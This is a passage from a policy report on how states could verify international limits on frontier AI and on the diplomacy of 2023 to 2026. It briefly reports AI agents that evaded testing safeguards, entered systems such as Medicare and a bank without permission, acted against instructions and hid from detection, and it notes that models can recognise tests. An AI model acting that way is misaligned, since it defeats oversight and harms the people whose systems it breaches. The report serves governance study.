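Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving around a million chips, or about 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. That would still be enough for many large data centres.

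Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for the largest sites. Under a treaty, owners would declare the locations of the rest.

A chip register would expose fewer secrets than any check on the models, but a rival would still learn from it how much computing power a country has and where it is. This is a mild form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

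### Finding data centres from outside

States can look for undeclared data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building its size. In one public test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Below that size, data centres look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. Electricity records become less useful for the same reason, and foreign inspectors could get those records only with the help of local power companies.

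These results are for sites that nobody tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger size would be hard to conceal. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Whether a hidden site matters depends on the treaty's cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compare draft agreements with caps ranging from 10²⁴ operations, proposed by Scher and colleagues, to 10²⁷. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach each cap with H100 chips running at half their rated speed.

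| Cap on one training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 23 days | 2 days | 6 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 8 months | 23 days | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 63 years | 6 years | 8 months |

A strict cap is therefore much harder to verify than a loose one. A state would have to hide a site of the size that is hardest to conceal to break a cap of 10²⁷ within a year. But it could break a cap of 10²⁴ in about three weeks using a site too small for satellites to identify reliably, so treaty members would have to rely on the chip register and on people who knew about the site.

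### Inspectors and informants

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need little new technology, so governments could start them soonest. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A large training project needs engineers, suppliers and managers, which helps inspectors, but a government that can imprison whistleblowers has some power to keep them quiet.

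Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argue that physical inspection of data centres can often replace them. An inspector can count chips, check the cabling and confirm that a machine is off.

However, visits also put more secrets at risk. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a human inspector notices and remembers things unrelated to the treaty, whereas both sides can read a computer program in advance and confirm that it will pass on only the agreed result. Most recent research therefore tries to automate inspections.

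### Checking the work without seeing it

The other three methods that Baker and colleagues describe are technical. Security features inside a chip could record what it does, devices on the network could record the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure power use to reveal undeclared work. Features inside the chip could give the most complete picture, but a government would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. China and the United States have little reason to trust each other's designs for this purpose.

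Separate devices avoid part of this problem, and owners could add them to the chips they already have. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how they might work:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data passing through a data centre and calculate hashes of it.
2. The other government receives only the hashes. The owner keeps the data.
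3. That government later picks a random sample of the hashes, and the owner loads the matching data into a sealed group of computers.
4. Those computers rerun the work, compare it with the hashes and release only an answer in a form that both sides have agreed on.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and to take only weeks or months to install. Nobody has built such a system, and it would still need guards or cameras to prevent tampering.

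The results are also difficult to interpret. Two computers that run the same calculation often produce slightly different numbers because they round at different points. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way for customers to check AI companies' work by rerunning it, accepts differences below a set tolerance. A treaty would need a similar tolerance, and rivals could disagree about how large it should be. Cankaya adds that a mismatch may come from cheating, a software fault or a random hardware error. False alarms would soon destroy the agreement if governments treated every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let countries cheat without consequences. The draft calls for an agreed series of follow-up investigations but does not specify them.

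### What trials have shown

The most advanced trial so far tested a model while keeping both the model and the test questions secret. Normally, either the outside tester sends its questions to the developer, which could train the model on them, or the developer hands over the model's weights. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, could allow testing without either disclosure.

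In the procedure described in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), either the developer or the tester rents an enclave from a cloud company. The enclave issues a signed hash of its software, so both can confirm that it is running the agreed program. Each side then uploads its secret material and approves the other's code before the test runs. The side that rented the enclave can also switch it off, but has no other extra power.

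A small pilot in 2024 had tried this with GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions. The organisers were the British AI safety institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes the software. Harack wrote in April 2026 that the same approach could be applied at scale immediately. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* is more cautious, reporting that the pilot gave feedback on the security and other features still needed to protect real secrets.

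*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an August 2026 trial that involved Google DeepMind and used real secrets. AVERI, an American research institute, and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. According to OpenMined, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

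This is an advance, but the account comes from the organisations that ran the trial, all of which wanted it to succeed. The trial used a small model, and the enclaves ran in Google's own cloud. Harack considers such enclaves good enough for commercial models but would not rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes that rivals check each other's records in a neutral data centre they jointly oversee. Harack expects a robust system to take a few more years of research, engineering and policymaking.

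Checks on how chips are used are at an earlier stage. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project, using 16 H100 chips in a working research centre, to test equipment that is meant to show where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. A government-funded institute will try to defeat the equipment without showing Lucid the test plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails. One target is to estimate the amount of computation from power use to within 10 percent.

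Lucid says that the system is not ready for a treaty and that nobody knows how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes another pilot, which will rerun work recorded on a single rack of chips. Both companies give modest assessments even though they sell or develop this technology. Lucid cites a status report by Amodo that finds significant progress on the algorithms for rerunning work but rates the physical security and installation of the equipment as behind schedule. Hostile testing of the method had not started.

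### How a threshold wears out

Better training methods would wear out a cap like Scher and colleagues' even if monitoring were perfect. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will fit under a cap of 10²⁴ after *t* years, where

*rᵗ* = 10, so *t* = log 10 / log *r*

At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, this takes about 2.1 years. At a sixfold rate, it takes about 1.3 years.

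Nobody knows the rate precisely. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That range equals an improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so the cap in the example could last from 1.4 to 3.9 years. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, and the computation needed for a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack, could fall at a different rate. Developers can also add abilities after the main training run with relatively little computation. Of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the one by Scher and colleagues gives a figure for this later training, 10²³ operations.

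Treaty members could keep lowering the cap, but they would have to find smaller and smaller sites. If they lowered it from 10²⁴ to 10²³, 100 chips could reach it in 23 days, and fewer would be needed if the chips were faster. The chip register would still work because it tracks each chip regardless of site size, but finding unregistered chips would become almost impossible.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could verify a research ban like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, but it does not settle which research the ban should cover, which inspectors would need to know first. Large experiments use many chips, so monitoring would catch some of them. But a few people with a small computer can start work on a new idea, and inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews and informants to find evidence of it.

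*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop developing more capable AI while their stock of chips keeps growing. A country that secretly resumed development would have more computing power than when the pause began, so it would advance faster. In the main example, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, but less than six if it resumed after two years. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the other country has to notice and respond, so it needs better monitoring to deter cheating.

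In this example, monitoring becomes too expensive to justify after about 19 months. If it cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start at all. Gan chose the numbers for illustration, so they are not forecasts for a real pause. The example also leaves out the risk that monitoring exposes secrets, which could shorten the agreement further. But the mechanism is plausible and suggests that a long pause would need limits on new chips as well as on training.

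### No scale for safety

Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they have no agreed way to measure whether an AI model is safe. Baker and colleagues say verification could show whether a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, or whether the model scored below a set mark on a test of dangerous abilities. Deciding whether a model that met those rules was safe enough would take a separate analysis.

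Tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. A model that completes a realistic cyberattack in a test clearly has that ability, but if it fails, a more skilled user might still succeed with different instructions or better tools. Developers have also found that some models can recognise a test, so they might behave differently in ordinary use. Companies also keep training their models and connecting them to new tools, while a test result applies only to the version tested.

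Harack notes that secret questions make it harder for a developer to prepare a model for a particular test. But secrecy would also make a bad result easier to dispute, because the developer's government could not see the questions. Enclaves can prove that the agreed test ran on the right model, but not that the test was a fair measure of danger.

Governments could still agree that passing a fixed set of tests counts as compliance. Inspectors would have something definite to check, and the tests would probably stop some dangerous models. But the rule's effectiveness would be limited by the quality of the tests, and governments would have to replace them often. A compute threshold is easier to measure but gives even less information about a particular model.

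### Which rules could states check?

The table gives a rough judgement on each kind of rule. It assumes that governments want an agreement enough to admit inspectors.

| Rule | Who would check | Main secrets at risk | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register new chips and declare large data centres | Inspectors at factories and data centres, plus satellites | Amount and location of computing power | Possible now |
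| No training above a high cap, such as 10²⁷ operations | The same, plus intelligence agencies and whistleblowers | Some details of how data centres work | Largely possible now |
| No training above a low cap, such as 10²⁴ operations | The same, after a search for undeclared chips | The same | Later, and less reliable as training becomes more efficient |
| Run agreed tests on a particular model before release | Safety institutes using secure enclaves | Weights and test questions | Shown between cooperating organisations; later between rivals |
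| Use monitored chips only for approved work | Network taps and a neutral data centre | Models, customer data and possibly military work | Later, if hostile testing succeeds |
| Do no research that makes AI more capable | Interviewers, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | Unpublished ideas | Weak |
| Release only safe models | Nobody, until there is an agreed measure | Not applicable | Not possible now |

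Rules on how people use AI are even harder to check than rules on training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) focuses on unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised use to future research. Cankaya considers using an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect, because the model and the chips are both legal. Shavit considers policing what people run on their own computers unacceptable.

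If governments wanted an agreement soon, they could begin with chip registers, visits to large data centres and a high cap on training compute. These measures would make it hard to keep a very large project secret while exposing relatively little sensitive information. They would not stop smaller projects that relied on better methods, which keep improving. The checks for a stricter agreement need several years of engineering, which governments could fund before they agree on any rules.

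## The diplomatic record on frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

None of the international AI agreements announced between 2023 and 2026 gives one state the right to inspect another's developers. Most are declarations without legal force. Still, a government's decision to sign or not sign suggests what it thinks it would gain or lose from binding rules.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China signed the closing declaration along with the United States, the EU and other countries, according to Computer Weekly. The signatories agreed to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI, but the passages printed in IT-Online's *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI* (2023) leave each country to classify those risks by its own "national circumstances".

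A smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further, agreeing with leading developers that government bodies would test new models before and after release, as Out-Law News reported in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. The group included the United States and Britain but not China. This fits Poirier and Hoffman's suspicion about large forums.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made voluntary safety commitments. They promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below agreed thresholds (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*). They planned to define those thresholds with governments and others before the next summit, in France. Twenty-seven countries and the EU also signed a statement agreeing to work on common thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that evades human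 oversight or helps terrorists make chemical weapons (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*). China did not sign that statement.

The Paris summit of February 2025 set no thresholds. France had renamed it the AI Action Summit and widened its scope to include innovation and economic opportunity. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that company safety frameworks were presented in hotels around the city because the official programme had no room for them. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Transformer's *Leaked* examined a draft of the closing statement, which built on none of the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul.

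China signed the final statement of the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain's government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions of national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The American vice president, JD Vance, instead warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

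The summits had become larger and less focused on safety. Indian officials expected 250,000 people at the next one, in New Delhi in February 2026. As the summit opened, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that it would probably produce no meaningful agreement on international governance, partly because it was too crowded.

The Council of Europe's convention, the first international treaty devoted to AI, covers little of what a frontier AI safety regime would need to cover. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention needs five ratifications and had only one by October 2026. It takes effect at least three months after the fifth, so it cannot enter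 into force before February 2027.

### Breaches and the September call

In the summer of 2026, the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face and Medicare gave governments real examples of a danger that earlier summits had discussed mostly as a possibility. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The signatories cited AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and the European Commission. Australia's prime minister, who confirmed the Medicare breach that month, also signed.

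The breaches probably made the call more urgent, but they were not its only cause. Government leaders had met AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, before the July breach. The signatories also cited warnings from scientists and the AI companies.

They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore creating a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems crossed defined capability thresholds.

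The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the leaders as urging binding safety measures. Their call is not binding, leaves the thresholds undefined, and sets no penalty for countries that stay out. The United States, China, Britain and France stayed out at first, and India did not sign either. By late October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call, but a government that refused still lost nothing except perhaps some goodwill.

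### Three days at the UN

The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that some companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the three main threats. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents.

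The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, also asked for international rules. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building systems that let states assess frontier models.

*AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express by a technology policy adviser, notes that industries rarely seek their own regulation. But DuPont and other American chemical companies had commercial reasons for supporting the treaties on CFCs and chemical weapons. AI developers could have similar motives, though they may also believe their own warnings. The industry is also divided. The heads of Meta and of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, favour continuing development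 at full speed.

At the same meeting, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralised international control of AI. The Security Council could impose AI rules on every UN member, as it did with Resolution 1540 on weapons materials, but the United States or China could veto them.

Three days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that it was too late to ask for a halt because of the superpowers' rivalry and the companies' financial incentives. He proposed that states explore "all options", including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He also suggested an institution that could set technical standards for AI, citing the UN's telecommunications agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models. Garekar reported that Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, made a similar call for a common legal framework.

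Balakrishnan compared the rules he wanted to traffic lights, which drivers understand the same way in New York and Beijing. The comparison suits technical standards, since everyone benefits from sharing them. It suits limits on training less well, because a developer that complied could lose its lead to one that didn't.

### The White House accord and the Beijing channel

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord. It recommends that companies monitor their own models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire outside auditors and give oversight to an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

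The one-page accord is worded to avoid imposing a duty. Its signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers, and the word "will" appears only in their promise to meet regularly on standards and best practices. A former official of the US committee that screens foreign investment says in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could prove a company had broken such a promise. The committee's own agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord also does not change the companies' commercial incentives.

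The United States was opening a channel to China even as it rejected global control. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two governments then announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's government uses "AI".

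In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that neither side has explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each would tell the other. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, gave more detail on the dialogue in November. He said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

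A warning channel is one of the easiest things for rivals to agree on, because it exposes few secrets, slows no developer and lets each side decide what to report. It could prevent a disaster, for example if one government used it to tell the other that an escaped AI agent was not a deliberate attack.

Such a channel also has to stay open when relations are bad. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they used it little (UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*). Their defence officials started a separate working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026.

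### Paris, Shenzhen and Bridgetown

France had not joined the September call, but on 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting that produced a separate text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It cites the September call and the Security Council meeting as groundwork, and its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.

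The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared public collection and to improve early warnings of serious incidents. Developers promised to report known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators and build in ways to shut their models down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

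The Paris Call's first signatories were six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The French group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). It contains no shared limits on risk, more than two years after governments and companies promised in Seoul to work on them.

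Other governments at the meeting had their own plans. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchange but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). Common evaluations would be hard to achieve if each country kept its own method.

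Trump and Xi met again that month around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. By contrast, in November 2024 the White House had published a narrower understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

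An oral understanding may still influence military planning, but outsiders cannot tell what it covers. A human could be "involved" by choosing each target or by approving hundreds that a computer chose. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. China's military also wants AI because it speeds up decisions, and a strict rule could take away that advantage.

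Smaller states had a larger role in Bridgetown, where the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety later in November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a framework with common safety measures, coordinated testing and independent oversight of frontier models. According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the organisers wanted principles and methods that countries could adapt to their own systems, rather than a treaty or compulsory rules.

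Guterres also proposed a fund to help countries test AI in local conditions. A UN official said at the summit that high-income countries had about 500 teams that could respond to AI incidents and low-income countries had six. The fund would give poorer countries a reason to join, but unlike the Montreal Protocol's fund, it would not pay countries to give up anything harmful. It also would not address the harder problem of limiting the countries that lead in AI.

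### What governments want

Trump opposes global regulation of AI, arguing that the technology is "almost completely good" and that outside rules would destroy its potential. He acknowledges that it has "some bad elements" and needs watching. His administration prefers to leave most of the policing to American companies and to deal with China directly.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, gives a reason for American resistance to international constraints that does not depend on Trump. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies, so it can regulate them at home if it chooses and has no incentive to let other governments constrain them. This argument is strong for American models, but refusing international constraints leaves the United States exposed to accidents in China.

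China regulates AI closely at home. Developers must register certain algorithms, follow rules on generative AI and label synthetic content. Abroad, China presents AI as part of every country's right to development, supports governance through the UN and has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Many developing countries find this attractive. Many companies in Asia, Africa and Latin America already build on Chinese models that anyone can download.

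But China rejects a slowdown. Balakrishnan attributed this to China's history. It missed the industrial revolution and then suffered more than a century of humiliation and unequal treaties, he said, and it has "absolutely no intention" of missing this one. Wilkinson and colleagues add that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. That would rule out some kinds of verification, but not a chip register, which would not need such access. China has so far given up little by supporting the UN, since no UN text would limit its developers.

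The European Union has the strictest binding law on frontier AI, and several of its leaders signed the September call. These leaders also want Europe to catch up in AI. On 2 December, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, launched projects with eight European industrial companies, including Mistral and the chip-machine maker ASML. "We are convinced that we can win this race," Macron said (HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*). The joint declaration asked for simpler regulation, among other things (Digi24's *Opt giganți industriali se aliază pentru a câștiga cursa AI*). Stubb, who had started the September call, also attended the launch.

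These aims are compatible if safety rules are light, but they would conflict under a cap on training, because Europe would have to stop before it had caught up. European leaders may therefore be less willing to accept strict limits than their signatures suggest.

Middle powers, countries with some influence but no leading AI developer, mostly want access to the technology and a say in its rules. Singapore argues that a lasting agreement must give every state a meaningful stake. Poorer countries often put access to chips, data and models before regulation. Asked about an AI agent that hacked a bank in her country, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said the laboratory behind the model should be held accountable, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. She also wanted governments to be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency.

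### How the instruments compare

The table applies the three tests, counting the United States and China as the states that matter.

| Instrument | Does it create a legal duty? | Have the states that matter joined? | Has conduct changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | Both | Britain and the United States announced safety institutes around the time of the summit |
| Bletchley testing arrangement, 2023 | No | United States only | Institutes have tested some models before release |
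| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | No | Companies joined, including one from China | Some companies published safety frameworks, which a few already had; no common thresholds |
| Seoul government statement, 2024 | No | United States only | No common thresholds |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | No | China only | No clear effect |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes, once in force | The United States signed but has not ratified; China is outside | No effect yet |
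| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes, for companies that offer models in the EU | It does not need their consent | Several American developers accepted detailed safety procedures |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | No | Neither | Too early to tell |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | American companies and the US president | Too early to tell |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No | Both | Contacts have begun |
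| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | Neither, though American companies signed | Too early to tell |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | No written text | Both, by Bessent's account | Outsiders cannot check |
| Singapore's proposed convention and the Bridgetown framework | Nobody has negotiated a text | Not yet open to join | None |

The United States and China have joined the same instrument only when it required very little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call these agreements shallow. The EU AI Act requires more, but it relies on Europe's power over its own market rather than on American or Chinese consent.

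### Market access

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Companies that offer the largest models have extra duties, including testing them for safety, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models against theft. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

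Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI. Signatories to its safety chapter accept that managing severe risks will often require at least the state of the art. They also agree to evaluate a model throughout its life and keep checking that their protections work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act.

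Google's choices offer some evidence that market access matters. It signed the European code, which helps companies comply with a law that carries large fines, but it was not among the first signatories of the Paris Call, which has no sanctions. Other reasons may explain the difference, and some of the code's signatories were already doing much of what it requires. Still, American developers have made more detailed promises under a regional law than at any summit.

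A strict rule in one market can spread to others because training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer has little reason to train one for Europe and a less safe one for everyone else. But the developer can delay a release in Europe or withhold it, as Meta did in 2024 with models that processed images, citing uncertainty about European regulation. Europe also has much less to regulate when a company uses a model only inside its own laboratories or sells it only elsewhere.

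Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to combine their markets in a coalition that could include India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises their article, the coalition would admit only companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. Members would share testing facilities and agree on red lines before the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that market access should depend on agreeing to the Paris Call's principles. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by then, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

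The size of its market limits what such a coalition could demand. Suppose a developer earns 100 units a year, including 25 from the coalition's members. If audits cost 3, the developer would accept them to keep those sales. If the coalition demanded a pause that cost 40, the developer would leave the market and lose only 25. The coalition could therefore use market access to spread testing and audits, but probably not to stop the race.

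The trade pressure behind TRIPS is only partly encouraging as a precedent, because the states with the largest markets also owned most of the technology. The coalition here would be threatening to refuse technology that its own companies and citizens want, and its members would have to expect retaliation. Wilkinson and colleagues say that fear of an American backlash has already helped shift the EU's focus from safety towards competitiveness, and that anxiety about access has made middle powers less willing to regulate strictly.

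Europe also depends on the United States and China for technology. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said on 2 December that both countries had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year. If they can cut off Europe, a European threat to cut off their companies is less believable. The coalition's members also have not shown that they would act together. India had not signed the September call, and neither Japan nor Britain was among the Paris Call's first signatories.

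### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis might end the deadlock, but better summits will not. They imagine AI failures that freeze financial markets, an autonomous weapon that provokes a deadly response, or a system that escapes human control. Such an event would leave less time for decisions, weaken vetoes and make inaction look worse than cooperation. They want governments to prepare for a disaster, though they do not want one to happen.

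Their examples include the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to new international safety norms. Within five months, states adopted a convention that obliges them to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and it took effect a month later. But a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations came only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports, without inspectors or penalties. Chernobyl is good evidence that a crisis can quickly produce a duty to warn others, but weaker evidence that it can produce strict controls.

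The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 led to larger changes, including the creation of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, and stricter capital rules for banks. Regulators already had a committee in Basel that wrote such rules, which supports the paper's claim that governments respond best when they can build on existing institutions. The states with the largest financial markets had also suffered heavy losses and wanted reform.

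WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world in 2017, is a less convincing example. Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with strengthening national cybersecurity agencies and helping to clarify norms between states. But a UN group of experts on those norms deadlocked the same year over self-defence and the laws of war. According to The Indian Express, an earlier group had agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015, after more than a decade of work, and the UN's permanent forum on the subject still has no binding rules.

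A few cases cannot show how often crises lead to cooperation, especially when researchers choose them partly for their lessons. Wilkinson and colleagues include the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning and accept that crises have not reliably produced good governance. Hiroshima is the hardest case for their argument, because the Baruch Plan failed the following year even though governments had seen what the bomb could do.

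The breaches of 2026 were only a mild test of the argument, because nobody died and the leading powers suffered little harm. Declarations, a voluntary accord and a plan for a warning channel followed within months, but the American government still opposed global regulation in November. A much worse incident might have a different effect, but it could also make cooperation harder. If American officials blamed a Chinese system for a disaster, or Chinese officials blamed an American one, the accusing government might decide to build more powerful systems to defend itself.

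For this reason, the response may depend on whether governments can quickly agree on what happened. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend private channels between officials and experts, better information from companies, and a formal role for safety institutes in emergencies. They also want tools for shutting models down and red lines that governments have agreed in advance. Most of these measures would be useful even without a crisis.

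The Chatham House paper also proposes drafting treaties now and keeping them ready. It suggests that negotiators could make progress by leaving enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments approve the treaty and bring it into force. A ready text would save time in an emergency. But the Baruch Plan failed on these deferred questions, and governments would have to settle them while still arguing about who had caused the emergency.
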